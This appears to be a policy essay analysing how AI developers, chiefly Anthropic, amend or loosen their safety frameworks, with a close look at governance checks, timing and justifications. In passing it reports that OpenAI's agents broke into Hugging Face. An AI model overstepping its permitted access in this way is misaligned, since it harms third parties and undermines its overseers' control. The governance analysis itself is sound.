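The Trust cannot directly block a change to the RSP. Anthropic distinguishes between consultation and approval elsewhere in the policy. When it chooses outside reviewers, for example, it promises to "consult with the Board and obtain the approval of the LTBT". If consultation included a veto, Anthropic would not need both words. CNA's *Anthropic adds former Harvard science dean to oversight body* similarly describes the Trust as advising the company's leaders on major decisions about AI risks.

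The Trust does have indirect power over amendments through the board, which votes on them. According to Anthropic's *S-1*, the document it filed in October 2026 to sell shares to the public, the Trust can generally elect and remove a majority of directors. If directors approved a revision that the Trust opposed, the Trust could replace them.

That would be a slow remedy. The revision might take effect before the Trust had found new directors, and Anthropic might release a model under it in the meantime. The new directors would then have to restore the old promise, and under the policy the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer would have to propose the change. The board could replace a chief executive who refused, but that would be a drastic way to restore one promise.

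The Trust can also lack a majority on the board when one of its seats is vacant. In early October, the pseudonymous writer loops (2026), in *Anthropic's corporate structure*, described a board with seven seats. Shareholders had filled their three, and the Trust had filled three of its four. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, could break a tie. If the Trust's three directors had voted against an amendment he proposed and the other three had voted for it, he could have cast the deciding vote. This was the structure before Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, and loops expected the company to amend its certificate of incorporation again before then, so the vacancy and the tie-break may no longer exist.

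Commentators also dispute whether the Trust's hold on the board is secure. An older critique, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, modify or abolish the Trust. loops found nothing in the pre-offering certificate that let other shareholders override it, and inferred that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement, which is not public. Under the S-1, the seven co-founders have 50.1 percent of the votes on general shareholder matters, but those votes do not elect the Trust's directors. A special class of stock also lets employees vote on certain limited matters. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, blogger thezvi concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust.

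If thezvi is right, the Trust can resist ordinary investors but not a united company. It would then be useful when investors want a looser policy and the founders do not. It would be much less useful if the founders wanted to loosen the policy, and the chief executive, who proposes every amendment, is a founder.

Formal power over a board can also fail in practice. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public, Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?*, recalls that OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman in November 2023 and that he returned four days later, after employees revolted and investors applied pressure. Most of the directors who had removed him then left. If Anthropic's Trust dismissed the company's directors over a safety policy, it could meet similar resistance.

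Anthropic's board also has a safety and risk committee. Its members are Vas Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, and the Trust chose both. The committee would be a natural group to examine a proposed revision, but the amendment rule gives the vote to the board and does not mention the committee.

The board could also remove the Trust's strongest powers under the RSP without the Trust's consent, because it only has to consult the Trust before amending the policy. These powers include the Trust's right to approve reviewers and its veto over Risk Reports that rely on competitors.

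Anthropic has already used an amendment to narrow another internal check. Until July 2026, it had to share unredacted Risk Reports with all regular-clearance staff, but version 3.4 only requires sharing them with at least 200 employees. That minimum is less than 4 percent of the roughly 5,300 employees Anthropic had at the end of September, by thezvi's figures. The company explained that, as it grows, some information is too sensitive to circulate widely. The rest of the regular-clearance staff still receive lightly redacted copies. The company's reason is sensible, but fewer people can now compare the full report with the public one.

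### OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's internal bodies

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group approves the threat models behind the Preparedness Framework's thresholds, so it has some influence over what the framework means even when the text stays the same. Suppose the High threshold for cybersecurity rests on a threat model in which criminals attack hospitals. If the group approved a new threat model limited to attacks on power grids, an AI model that helped only with attacks on hospitals might no longer count as High.

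OpenAI's November post covered only decisions on particular models, and made it optional to involve the group and a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board in them. A body with a say in whether OpenAI releases a model may have no power to stop OpenAI from changing the conditions for release, and that power matters more while the company is rewriting its framework.

Google DeepMind's framework named three councils that served as an internal check on the company's decisions, until version 3.0 replaced them with an "appropriate governance function".

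The names told outsiders little about who sat on the councils or how they voted. But a journalist or a member of parliament could at least have asked whether a particular council had reviewed a particular model, and a former member could have answered. With the new wording, outsiders cannot tell:

- whether the function is a committee or one executive
- whether it belongs to Google DeepMind or to its parent company
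- whether the same people decide each time
- whether those people are also responsible for launching the product

Google DeepMind may still use the same three councils, but it could stop using them without revising its framework, and nobody comparing versions of the framework would notice. Readers also cannot tell whether the same people approve both launches and changes to the rules for launches.

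### Five routes to the same release

Without amending its framework, a developer can still release a model that the rules seem to forbid. It can grant an exception, approve interim measures, accept the remaining risk, or interpret the rules differently.

A hypothetical framework forbids releasing a model unless its filters block 99 percent of dangerous biology requests. Other clauses let the chief executive exempt a single model, approve temporary substitutes, or accept the remaining risk if the benefits are large enough. A new model's filters block 95 percent, and the company wants to release it on Friday.

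| Route | What the company does | What happens to the rule | Public trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amendment | The board lowers the figure to 95 percent | It is looser for every later model | A new version that anyone can compare with the old one |
| Exception | The chief executive excuses this model | The text stays the same | None, unless the framework requires disclosure |
| Interim measures | The chief executive accepts the weaker filters plus human checks on suspicious accounts | The text stays the same | None, unless the framework requires disclosure |
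| Leftover risk | The chief executive decides that the benefits justify the remaining risk | The text stays the same | A published explanation, if the framework requires one |
| Interpretation | The safety officer decides that vague requests in the test are not "dangerous", which raises the score to 99 percent | The text stays the same but means less | Usually none |

In every row, the public gets the same model with the same filters on Friday. Only the amendment necessarily changes the framework's text, so it is the only route that comparing versions would reliably reveal. Zhu's count of weakened commitments therefore can't include a rule that a developer left unchanged in the text but stopped applying.

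An amendment isn't necessarily the worst choice, because critics can quote a standard that a company has openly lowered, while a company that stretches a definition can go on advertising the higher figure. But an amendment affects every later model, and an exception covers only one. A developer that grants the same exception for three models in a row has in effect amended the rule without publishing anything.

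In 2024 Anthropic changed its tests for whether a model could act autonomously without updating its RSP. The first RSP had specified placeholder tasks, which the company replaced with tasks that it considered a better measure of work "taking an expert 2-8 hours". Anthropic later acknowledged that, on one reading of an ambiguous passage, it should have updated the policy too, and the board would have had to approve the change after consulting the Trust. The company had followed another reading, which did not require this approval. The new tests may well have been better, and Anthropic disclosed the problem itself when it published version 2.0, but the public learned about the choice only after the company had made it.

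Version 2.0 also removed the need for such amendments. Anthropic stopped relying on tests specified in advance, partly because its best tests changed so often that having the board approve each one would be impractical. It concluded more generally that its policies needed more flexibility. Such flexibility moves decisions from the board to the staff, because the board votes only on what is in the text.

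Under the same version, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures without changing the policy. In version 3.0, the main route became accepting leftover risk. Those two executives now make the final decision on whether a risk assessment is adequate and what to do with the model. Version 3.0 also required "separate internal reviewers" to comment on each Risk Report, but version 3.4 only requires Anthropic to solicit internal feedback.

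This route leaves a better public record than a private waiver would, because a Risk Report must explain whether the benefits justify the risks. The record can appear up to six months late, because Anthropic generally discloses departures from its safeguards in the next report. OpenAI can also use its competitor clause without amending its framework, but it must announce that it is doing so.

A developer can also use a different procedure to change a promise in a companion document. Anthropic must log a change to the RSP by the day it takes effect. Zhu reports that for its Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications within thirty days of a material update. If a commitment moves from the RSP to the Frontier Compliance Framework, Anthropic could therefore change it up to thirty days before explaining why.

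### Changes during testing

Version 3.4 of the RSP does not bar Anthropic from applying an amendment to a model it is already testing. Suppose testing begins on 1 March, and on 10 March early results suggest that the model has crossed a threshold. The board could approve a higher threshold on 12 March, and Anthropic could publish it the same day and truthfully announce on 15 March that the model was below the threshold. The changelog would show the new wording, but readers would need the dates of the tests to suspect a connection. Version 2.2, which took effect eight days before a launch, raised this suspicion.

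The first RSP also let Anthropic replace an overcautious test partway through, but training had to stay paused until the revision was complete, so each day the board took to decide lengthened the pause. Allowing such revisions is reasonable, because a company that finds a flaw in its test should not have to rely on the result. Under version 3.4, however, Anthropic can correct or loosen the test while work on the model continues.

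## Why do developers revise their frameworks?

A developer that loosens a test while work on a model continues may be fixing a flawed test or clearing the way for a release. The new text looks the same in both cases. Some revisions simply bring a framework into line with new laws, but the disputed ones need other evidence, which comes in three grades:

- The developer's stated reasons show which justification it is willing to defend in public. Readers can check whether the reasons fit the changes, but a company can leave out an embarrassing one.
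- Accounts by people involved can reveal when work on a revision began and what the staff worried about. Participants usually want to defend what they did, so their accounts are most convincing when they admit something awkward.
- Timing can rule out a cause that arose after the decision. It is much weaker at proving a cause, because several things often happen in the same month and a company may decide on a change long before publishing it.

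For xAI, outsiders have little besides timing. Zhu found no published explanation for any of its revisions.

### Learning from use

Anthropic's first year under its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) is the clearest case of a company revising rules after trying to follow them. Anthropic's *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* reports that the company found four shortfalls in its first compliance review. Anthropic explained each shortfall and how it responded in October 2024 in its log of policy changes.

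| Shortfall | Anthropic's explanation | What it changed |
|---|---|---|
| A round of tests finished three days late | The extra time let staff draw out the model's abilities better | The rule: the interval went from three months to six |
| Staff replaced the specified autonomy tests without updating the policy | The new tests were better, and the policy was ambiguous about updates | The rule: version 2.0 resolved the ambiguity |
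| Some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out abilities | The risk of badly underestimating the model was low | Its conduct: staff now track such gaps |
| Tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold safety buffer | Existing techniques could not predict the buffer with confidence | The rule: version 2.0 dropped the sixfold figure |

In three of the four cases, Anthropic changed the rule to be closer to what the company had done. It concluded from the review that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed to track compliance better.

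Anthropic said it lengthened the interval because testing every three months made staff put frequent tests ahead of thorough ones and left less time to improve their methods. In *Anthropic announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy*, a forum discussion, a critic quoted this explanation but still called the new schedule weaker than the original. The critic also wanted a firm commitment to a full assessment at least every six months, instead of only a promise to test "routinely".

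Doubling the interval can be both an honest correction and a way to make the rule fit what the company had already done. Companies often learn that a deadline is unrealistic by missing it, so a breach would come first whether the correction was sincere or self-serving. A one-week grace period would have covered a three-day delay. Doubling the interval makes sense if the old schedule was generally too tight, as Anthropic claimed, or if the company wanted plenty of slack.

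Anthropic disclosed the breach itself, which is some evidence of good faith. A comparison of its tests before and after the change would be better evidence, because it would show whether the public got more thorough tests in exchange for less frequent ones.

### Anthropic's reasons for version 3.0

When Anthropic released version 3.0 of its RSP in February 2026, it compared the first version's aims with its results. It had hoped the policy would push its own staff to build better safeguards and encourage competitors to adopt similar policies, and it said both had happened to some extent. It had also hoped that crossing a threshold would help convince other companies and governments to act. Anthropic gave three reasons why the old policy was not working as planned.

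One reason developers revise their frameworks is that it is difficult to prove which side of a threshold a model is on. Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that it can run quickly, so the company can no longer make a strong argument that their risk is low. But passing these tests doesn't prove that a model could guide an amateur through making a weapon. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial to find out more, and the results were still ambiguous. Such trials also take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish, so a finding that the tested model is safe would be weak evidence about the models people are using.

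Anthropic responded to this uncertainty by adding safeguards as a precaution. But the uncertainty still weakened the old plan, because a company that says it cannot rule out danger has a much weaker case for asking competitors to stop than one that can demonstrate the danger.

As its second reason, Anthropic said that governments had moved slowly on AI safety, that policy had shifted towards competitiveness and growth, and that safety had gained little traction at the federal level in the United States. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the chief executives of Anthropic and Google DeepMind had both recently suggested that no company could slow down alone without regulation. Anthropic's view is more credible because a competitor shares it, but both companies benefit if people accept it.

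The third reason was that one company might be unable to build the strongest safeguards alone. Anthropic cited a RAND report whose highest level of security for model weights, SL5, is meant to stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable hackers. According to the report, this level is "currently not possible" and is expected to require help from the national security community.

The example is somewhat extreme, because SL5 is one level above what Anthropic recommends at its AI research threshold, and the old RSP did not explicitly require it. Anthropic acknowledged that it could have defined the missing safeguards for its higher levels to be easy to meet, but said this would have undermined the spirit of the policy.

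Together, these reasons explain fairly well why Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but they explain some of the other weakenings in version 3.0 much less well. Keeping the promise to notify the US government when a model needed stronger protection would not have required Anthropic to lose ground to competitors or invent new security methods. Anthropic could also have kept its list of cyber abilities to investigate. The announcement discusses neither removal.

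### Karnofsky's account

Holden Karnofsky, who joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 to work mainly on the RSP, has given a longer account of the revision. He says he began pressing for it in February 2025, about a year before it took effect.

Karnofsky's emphasis differs from the company's. He says the revision was mainly meant to fix design flaws. He denies that it was prompted by a belief that current models posed a high catastrophic risk, or by a sudden realization that strong regulation was unlikely, which he thinks had been clear for some time. The two accounts are compatible, because political conditions can make a policy unworkable long before anyone rewrites it. But they suggest that the political climate of early 2026 did not prompt the revision.

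Karnofsky's main lesson was that safety goals work best when they are ambitious but achievable. He thinks the RSP got many teams at Anthropic to cooperate on filters that resist jailbreaks, and that the company would not have made its models as robust without something like it. He is less sure about security, where he thinks the policy may have drawn attention to a few prominent measures and away from many smaller improvements.

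Staff generally understood the next level, ASL-4, to require protection against state-backed attackers, and Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that their models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to build that protection in time without pausing development, potentially for years, or restricting the models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He did not think Anthropic should do either unilaterally.

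Karnofsky also says he felt enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities or that the safeguards were on track. If Anthropic declared that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds, its own policy could force it to stop work, which would greatly harm the company. He does not believe that Anthropic made any unreasonable decisions because of this pressure, but he wanted to remove it.

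This admission is the most useful part of Karnofsky's account because it is awkward for Anthropic. It also shows that revising a policy because of lessons learned is hard to separate from revising it because it is burdensome, since much of what the company had learned was that its own policy might soon become too burdensome to follow. Karnofsky wanted to change it before then, partly because he thought a last-minute retreat would send competitors a worse signal.

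Karnofsky works at Anthropic and takes significant responsibility for the revision, so he has reasons to present it favorably. He also knows his own motives better than those of the directors who approved it. Other executives have talked more about business. Chief executive Dario Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that the company faced "commercial pressure" (Angelo, 2026, *Hegseth issues an ultimatum to 'woke AI' startup Anthropic*).

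Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the change in version 3.0 was more about safety than competition, but his explanation also depends on competitors. He said that "it wouldn't actually help anyone" for Anthropic to stop training models, and that unilateral commitments made little sense if others were "blazing ahead". Fear of losing customers and fear of losing influence on safety could each explain the revision, and the public evidence does not show how much each mattered.

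### Did the Pentagon cause the change?

Anthropic released version 3.0 on Tuesday, 24 February 2026. The same day, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to let the military use Anthropic's models without the company's restrictions. If Anthropic refused, it could lose a contract worth up to $200 million and be treated as a risk to the military's supply chain.

Several outlets connected the two events. Engadget noted that they happened on the same day. Gizmodo's *Anthropic Rolls Back Safety Protocols* argued that it was hard not to see the revision in light of the ultimatum, but conceded that Anthropic might have made the change that week anyway. It also reported Anthropic's statement to the Wall Street Journal that the two were unrelated.

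CNN first reported that it was unclear whether Anthropic's revision of its framework was connected to the Pentagon's demands, in a story also carried by CP24 as *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise* (2026). A later version, Duffy and Eadicicco's *Anthropic ditches its core safety promise*, cites a source familiar with the matter who said the revision was separate from the Pentagon talks. Both versions quote Kaplan's interview with TIME, where he gave the pace of AI and the behavior of competitors as his reasons. None of these reports cites a document or witness linking the revision to the demands.

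The denials prove little, since one came from Anthropic and the other from an unnamed source who may work there. The subject of the dispute is better evidence. Axios' *Pentagon threatens to cut off Anthropic in AI safeguards dispute* (2026) reports that the Pentagon wanted to use AI models for "all lawful purposes", while Anthropic refused to allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Those limits concern what customers may do with a model, so removing a promise to pause training gave the Pentagon nothing it was publicly asking for.

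A concession to the military would more likely have appeared in Anthropic's terms of use. Gizmodo cites a Semafor report that Anthropic was willing to make such a concession, an exception for missile defense.

Karnofsky's dates are also evidence against the Pentagon theory. He was pressing for the revision in February 2025, a year before the ultimatum, and the negotiations that preceded the ultimatum lasted only months.

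Anthropic did not give way on its two limits afterwards either. The government designated the company a supply chain risk on 5 March, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #69*, and Fortune (2026) reported in June that the dispute was still unresolved. If Anthropic made the revision to placate the government, it failed, but the public record would look much the same if the revision had nothing to do with the dispute.

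Government pressure might still have influenced the timing of version 3.0 or how Anthropic described it. But the available evidence that Anthropic was responding to a broader political influence, the lack of regulation it cites, is much stronger than the evidence that it was responding to Hegseth.

### Do commitments loosen as they become costly?

Gallagher writes that the Midas Project has found a consistent pattern of developers putting model releases ahead of safety commitments when the two conflict. Reviewers for the Future of Life Institute described weaker pause promises as a "moving goalpost". Both observations fit the erosion hypothesis, under which developers loosen a promise mostly when a model is about to trigger it and have little reason to change promises that are easy to keep.

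The table compares the dates of some important changes with nearby models.

| Framework and date | Nearby model or finding | What the developer did | Fit with the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic 2.0, 15 Oct 2024 | First model under ASL-3 protections, seven months later | Allowed interim measures instead of a pause in deployment | Weak |
| Anthropic 2.1, 31 Mar 2025 | Claude Opus 4, 52 days later | Dropped its promise to define ASL-4 in advance, but added a threshold for state weapons programs | Mixed |
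| OpenAI 2, 15 Apr 2025 | First model to meet a Critical threshold, more than 16 months later | Added its competitor clause | Weak |
| Anthropic 2.2, 14 May 2025 | Claude Opus 4, eight days later | Excluded more insiders from its security standard | Strong |
| xAI, 20 Aug 2025 | Grok 4, released in July, had exceeded cyber thresholds in the draft | Left those thresholds out of the final version | Strong |
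| Anthropic 3.0, 24 Feb 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had struggled two weeks earlier to place below a threshold | Replaced that threshold and removed its general pause promise | Strong |
| OpenAI, no new version by late Nov 2026 | Astra met the Critical threshold for cybersecurity, announced 1 Sep 2026 | Left the requirement in place and paused work that did not meet new security rules | Against |

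Some coincidences are likely, even though the three strong cases look damning together. If a developer launches a major model every 90 days and publishes eight revisions on random dates, the number Anthropic has published so far, each revision has about a 9 percent chance of falling in the eight days before a launch (8 ÷ 90). The chance that at least one does is about 53 percent.

A revision's closeness to a model's launch is therefore weak evidence unless the revision also changes the rule that the model was about to trigger, as Anthropic's version 2.2 did. Karnofsky says that people disagreed about whether ASL-3 security had to stop skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, and he thinks that goal was unrealistic in the time Anthropic had. He isn't discussing the footnote in version 2.2, but his account makes it more likely that the company could not have met the broader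 reading of its standard when it launched Claude Opus 4. His account also supports a more innocent explanation, that Anthropic settled a real disagreement before the standard took effect.

The date of version 3.0 reveals less than it seems to about why Anthropic revised its framework. Karnofsky started pressing for the change a year before Anthropic published its difficulties with Claude Opus 4.6, so those difficulties can't have started the process, though the expectation of such a model could have. A company that plans ahead may loosen a promise as soon as it foresees that the promise will be hard to keep, long before a launch makes the difficulty visible to outsiders.

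That possibility could also explain the two weak cases, but it makes the prediction harder to test. If loosening a commitment early counts as foresight and loosening it late counts as desperation, a revision at almost any date fits the prediction. The best test is whether a developer keeps a promise once it has become burdensome.

With Astra, OpenAI has so far held back work instead of first rewriting its requirement for Critical models. However, loosening the rule would have been unusually hard to defend so soon after the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's response suggests that incidents can push a developer towards stricter rules, but this is one case, and the next version of its framework could loosen the requirement it has just followed.

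Another problem for the prediction is that companies have also weakened commitments that were easy to keep, such as Anthropic's commitment to notify the government and Microsoft's commitment to discuss its framework at a set interval. The growing burden of keeping commitments may explain the most important changes, but not the typical edit.

| Possible cause | Best evidence for it | What would count against it |
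|---|---|---|
| Learning from use | Anthropic disclosed its 2024 shortfalls and explained its changes; Karnofsky describes which parts of the RSP worked | Tests that became no more thorough after Anthropic lengthened the interval |
| Competition and weak regulation | Anthropic's announcement, Karnofsky's account and executives' interviews all mention one or both | Anthropic keeping its looser promises after a law imposed strict rules on all its main competitors |
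| Pressure from the Pentagon | The ultimatum and version 3.0 came on the same day | Drafts from before the dispute that already removed the promise to pause |
| Rising cost of a commitment | Karnofsky's admission about internal pressure, and the changes to rules that Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4 had made relevant | More cases like Astra, in which a developer keeps an expensive rule after a model triggers it |
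| Incidents | OpenAI tightened its practices after its agents broke into Hugging Face | A new Preparedness Framework that leaves those restrictions out |

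## When is loosening a commitment justified?

A company can loosen a rule for a selfish reason and still end up with a better rule, so a developer's motives don't determine whether a revision was justified. Most of the public argument concerns Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to end its promise to pause. Both sides largely agree about what changed, but they disagree about what Anthropic had promised and what it owed to people who believed the promise.

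### The case for revising

When Anthropic wrote version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), nobody had built the systems that its higher safety levels described, so it compared the work to "building the airplane while flying it". Drake Thomas, an Anthropic employee quoted in thezvi's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thinks such uncertainty is a reason to start with voluntary rules, because a company can drop a bad rule, while a government that had already put it into law would be stuck with it. He thinks that precise thresholds set years in advance turned out to be one such rule.

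A bad rule also does harm while it stays in force. Karnofsky, for example, felt pressure to conclude that models were below a threshold. He wants a safety policy to reduce risk as much as possible relative to the burden it puts on the business, because a company that bears a heavy burden for small gains may turn against the whole policy. The weakness of this approach is that the company estimates both the burden and the gain, and it feels the burden directly, while the absence of a catastrophe is harder to attribute to the policy.

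The third argument is that openly changing a commitment is better than quietly breaking it. Williams and Freund describe three options for a company that cannot build the required safeguards in time. It can pause, keep the promise but use an escape clause to avoid pausing, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the third. The blogger thezvi is much more critical of Anthropic's revision, but he thinks the company showed more integrity by announcing it than it would have by silently breaking the promise later.

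Anthropic could instead have kept the promise until a competitor met the conditions of the escape clause, and let someone outside the company decide whether they were met. Karnofsky considered waiting and leaned against it, partly because staff need to know whether to plan for achievable goals or for whatever would make the risk very low. This is a good reason to publish achievable goals but a weaker one to drop the promise, because a company can plan for what it expects to achieve and still stop if that proves inadequate. Karnofsky feared that such a stop could last for years.

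### The case against

A promise is most useful when it is hard to keep. Suppose a developer promises to pause if its safeguards are late, and they will be late in one of ten possible futures. If it drops the promise in that future, the promise never causes a pause. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher whom thezvi quotes, similarly says that the point of a commitment is that others can rely on it when conditions are unfavorable.

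Karnofsky argues that a promise can work without ever causing a pause, and says a voluntary pause was never a core goal of these policies. If a company would be embarrassed to miss its target, it may work harder, which makes its safeguards less likely to be late. But this depends on the company expecting real embarrassment, and it will expect less each time a commitment is loosened without consequences. thezvi complains that Karnofsky treats public anger at broken commitments as another reason to avoid making them, when that anger was the only thing enforcing them.

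Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, goes further, saying that AI companies renege on expensive safety promises "as soon as the bill comes due". He could recall only one partial exception. OpenAI later held back work on Astra, which is at least some evidence against such a sweeping claim. thezvi has said he will publicly admit he was wrong if Anthropic ever pauses for an extended period at significant cost. Anthropic has since postponed pre-training its next model by about two months, though people could reasonably disagree about whether that is long or costly enough.

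The other main objection is that people acted on the promise, as Anthropic encouraged them to. When Anthropic announced the first RSP, it hoped to inspire policymakers, nonprofits and other companies. In version 2.0, Anthropic called its safeguards "achievable with sufficient investment and advance planning" and said it would advocate for the whole industry to adopt them.

The evidence that people relied on a developer's commitments is strongest for employees. Ó hÉigeartaigh alleges that Anthropic used its commitments to recruit people who worried about safety. Thomas accepts that the RSP played some role in this, but thinks the impression that Anthropic would not push the frontier of AI capabilities mattered more.

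The effect on policymakers is less clear. Ó hÉigeartaigh says Anthropic and its staff used the RSP to argue for voluntary commitments when governments were more open to strict rules. Thomas replies that the aim was to show that such commitments worked, so that governments could later require them. Both could be right, because a voluntary trial can help prepare for a law and also give legislators a reason to delay it.

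Nobody has shown that a rival company accepted a costly limit because it expected Anthropic to pause. The effect on rivals may be more indirect. Stelling and colleagues point out that when one developer makes a specific commitment, others find it harder to claim that such a commitment is impractical. When Anthropic withdrew its promise, it made that claim easier again.

Karnofsky has said that he has seen surprisingly few specifics about who promised what and who made important plans because of those promises. The challenge is fair because much of the evidence is people's memories of private conversations.

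### Did Anthropic promise to pause unconditionally?

Anthropic always said that it could revise the RSP, but it gave readers reason to expect small revisions. In version 1.0, it printed the promise to pause in bold and described its main requirements for the next safety level as "difficult, binding constraints". It also said that it expected most updates to be "incremental", such as adding a safety level or slightly modifying its tests.

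Anthropic's first RSP made an exception for other developers' behavior only in an extreme emergency. IAPS's *Responsible Scaling*, a think tank's comparison of government guidance with company policy, called this "a narrow case". Version 2.0, released in October 2024, had a broader competitor clause, which Anthropic put in a footnote to the rule on policy changes. The first paragraph still described the RSP as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards, so someone who read only the summary could not tell that the promise was conditional.

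In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy in advance instead of invoking that footnote. thezvi compares the old wording to breaking glass in an emergency and describes the new position as holding back only if everyone relevant agrees.

Commenters on Karnofsky's post argued largely about what Anthropic's staff had told people. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, wrote that employees had told him more than a dozen times that the RSP bound the company even if it later wanted to back out. He exempted Karnofsky, whose statements he considered consistent. METR's original 2023 proposal, which Karnofsky helped develop, suggested an escape clause, but said that a developer using it should tell its employees, its board and the authorities that its scaling was no longer safe.

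Habryka's main written example is an old forum exchange in which a critic complained that the RSP was unclear about when Anthropic would pause. Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and accused the critic of not having read the policy. Hubinger now says he meant only that the policy was clear about where the lines were, not that Anthropic would never move them. Habryka objects that a company has not committed to stopping at a line if it can move the line whenever it likes.

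Thomas thinks this exchange is a poor example but concedes that much of the first RSP's text, and many employees' statements in 2023 and 2024, made the commitments sound far more ironclad than they turned out to be. He calls this poor judgment on his own part as well as others'. His admission is better evidence than either reading of Hubinger's comment, because he works at Anthropic and supports the revision.

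Karnofsky says he always expected such a new kind of policy to change fundamentally. But readers could not have known this, and Anthropic told them in the policy to expect mostly incremental changes. Anthropic kept a general right to revise the policy, but that gave people little warning that the company would remove the central promise.

### Six tests for loosening a commitment

These arguments don't support a ban on loosening, and almost nobody in the dispute wants one. thezvi says that essentially no critic thinks Anthropic should make a senseless pause just because it once promised to. Habryka calls the old RSP unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but also thinks people should hold the company accountable for having promised it. Taken together, the two sides' arguments suggest six questions to ask about any loosening:

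1. Did the developer learn something new about risk? Evidence that a rule protects people less than expected is a reason to change it. Evidence that it costs more than expected is not enough.
2. Does something equivalent replace the lost protection? If the old rule was merely clumsy, a better one should be able to do the same job.
3. Did the developer announce the change before the rule began to restrict it? A promise that lasts only until then gives no assurance.
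4. Did someone independent approve it? The developer benefits from the change, so it is a poor judge of its own case.
5. Did the developer tell the people who relied on the promise? They need to know that it is now weaker, and early enough to reconsider their own decisions.
6. Is the developer equally ready to tighten its rules? Honest learning should sometimes show that a rule was too lax.

The table applies the tests to three of Anthropic's revisions.

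| Test | Longer interval between tests (October 2024) | Fewer insiders covered by the security standard (May 2025) | End of the promise to pause (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New evidence about risk | Partly: a year of experience with rushed testing | No: an argument about threats, with no new data | Disputed |
| Equivalent protection | Partly: a fourfold rise in effective compute still triggered full testing | No | No, although existing safeguards stayed in place |
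| Announced before the rule restricted the developer | No: after a missed deadline | Barely: eight days before a launch | Yes, although a threshold was close |
| Independent approval | Limited | Limited | Limited |
| People who relied on it told | Yes, in the changelog | Partly: the changelog explained it, but the website called it minor | Yes, but only on the day |
| Readiness to tighten | Partly | Not in this revision | Doubtful |

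The approval test gives the same result each time because Anthropic used the same procedure, in which the board voted and the Long-Term Benefit Trust could only advise.

The longer interval between tests is the best justified of these changes, despite the missed deadline. Anthropic's reason was the quality of its tests, which affects safety as well as cost. The same revision also added a threshold for automated AI research.

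The change to the security standard is the least justified. Anthropic explained why theft by insiders mattered less than other threats, but it could have made the same argument when it wrote the standard seven months earlier. In the revised footnote, Anthropic said it was committed to strengthening its protections against insiders as it prepared for higher security levels. This replaced protection that was about to be required with a promise of protection later. If the footnote only settled an old disagreement about what the standard meant, the change weakened the commitment less.

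### Why the end of the pause promise is harder to judge

Whether Anthropic had new evidence about risk depends on whether "risk" means the overall danger to the world or the danger Anthropic itself creates. Evidence that competitors would continue even if Anthropic paused is relevant only to the first, because it suggests that a pause would protect people less than Anthropic had hoped. In 2023, Anthropic took the view that its own contribution to the danger mattered regardless of what others did, writing that the risk from other companies' models "does not mean it is acceptable for ours to" pose one. Someone who holds that view can accept everything Anthropic says about its competitors and still reject its conclusion.

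The new Risk Reports and Roadmap partly compensate for the lost promise, as Williams and Freund think, but they don't stop a dangerous model, so the protection isn't equivalent. Chris Painter of METR liked the emphasis on transparency but worried about a "frog-boiling" effect, in which danger rises slowly and no single moment sets off an alarm. The old thresholds were supposed to set off that alarm.

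Anthropic announced the main change clearly, but people outside the company had no warning. According to Thomas, staff could follow early discussions of something like version 3.0 from January 2025 and see similar drafts for at least three months before its release. Someone who joined Anthropic in mid-2025 because of the promise to pause could not have known from the public policy that colleagues were already discussing removing that promise. thezvi reports that the board approved the change only "very recently", so Anthropic could not have announced a decision much sooner, but it could have published a proposal.

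Anthropic's later revisions raise doubts about its readiness to tighten its commitments. Karnofsky wrote in February 2026 that the threshold for mandatory outside review should ideally be lower, and that a version such as 3.1 might change it. By July, Anthropic had made one of the two routes to that threshold harder to cross. But it had also given the Trust power to request a review sooner, so its record is mixed.

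### When the tests conflict

Developers get the best evidence about a rule by trying to follow it. If they must announce changes before the rule restricts them, they may have to decide before they know how well it works, but waiting for the evidence makes the change look self-serving. The decision to lengthen the test interval drew on a year of experience but followed a breach. Anthropic ended the promise to pause before it had to keep it, so it never found out whether a pause would have persuaded anyone else to act.

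Requiring a company to replace a safety commitment with equivalent protection can conflict with honesty. Sometimes a company cannot keep a promise and has nothing as good to replace it with. If it could not change the text until it found an equivalent, it would have to continue advertising a promise it did not expect to keep. The honest course is then to withdraw the promise and admit that the public is less protected, without presenting the replacement as an improvement.

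Fair-minded readers will weigh these tests differently. Someone who cares most about consequences may forgive poor notice if the new policy makes the world safer, while someone who thinks promises create duties may accept that Anthropic had to change course and still think it owes something to the people it misled. thezvi quotes the commentator 1a3orn, who noticed this split among critics and defenders of version 3.0, and Habryka, who replied that both sides were right.

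### Would such tests discourage promises?

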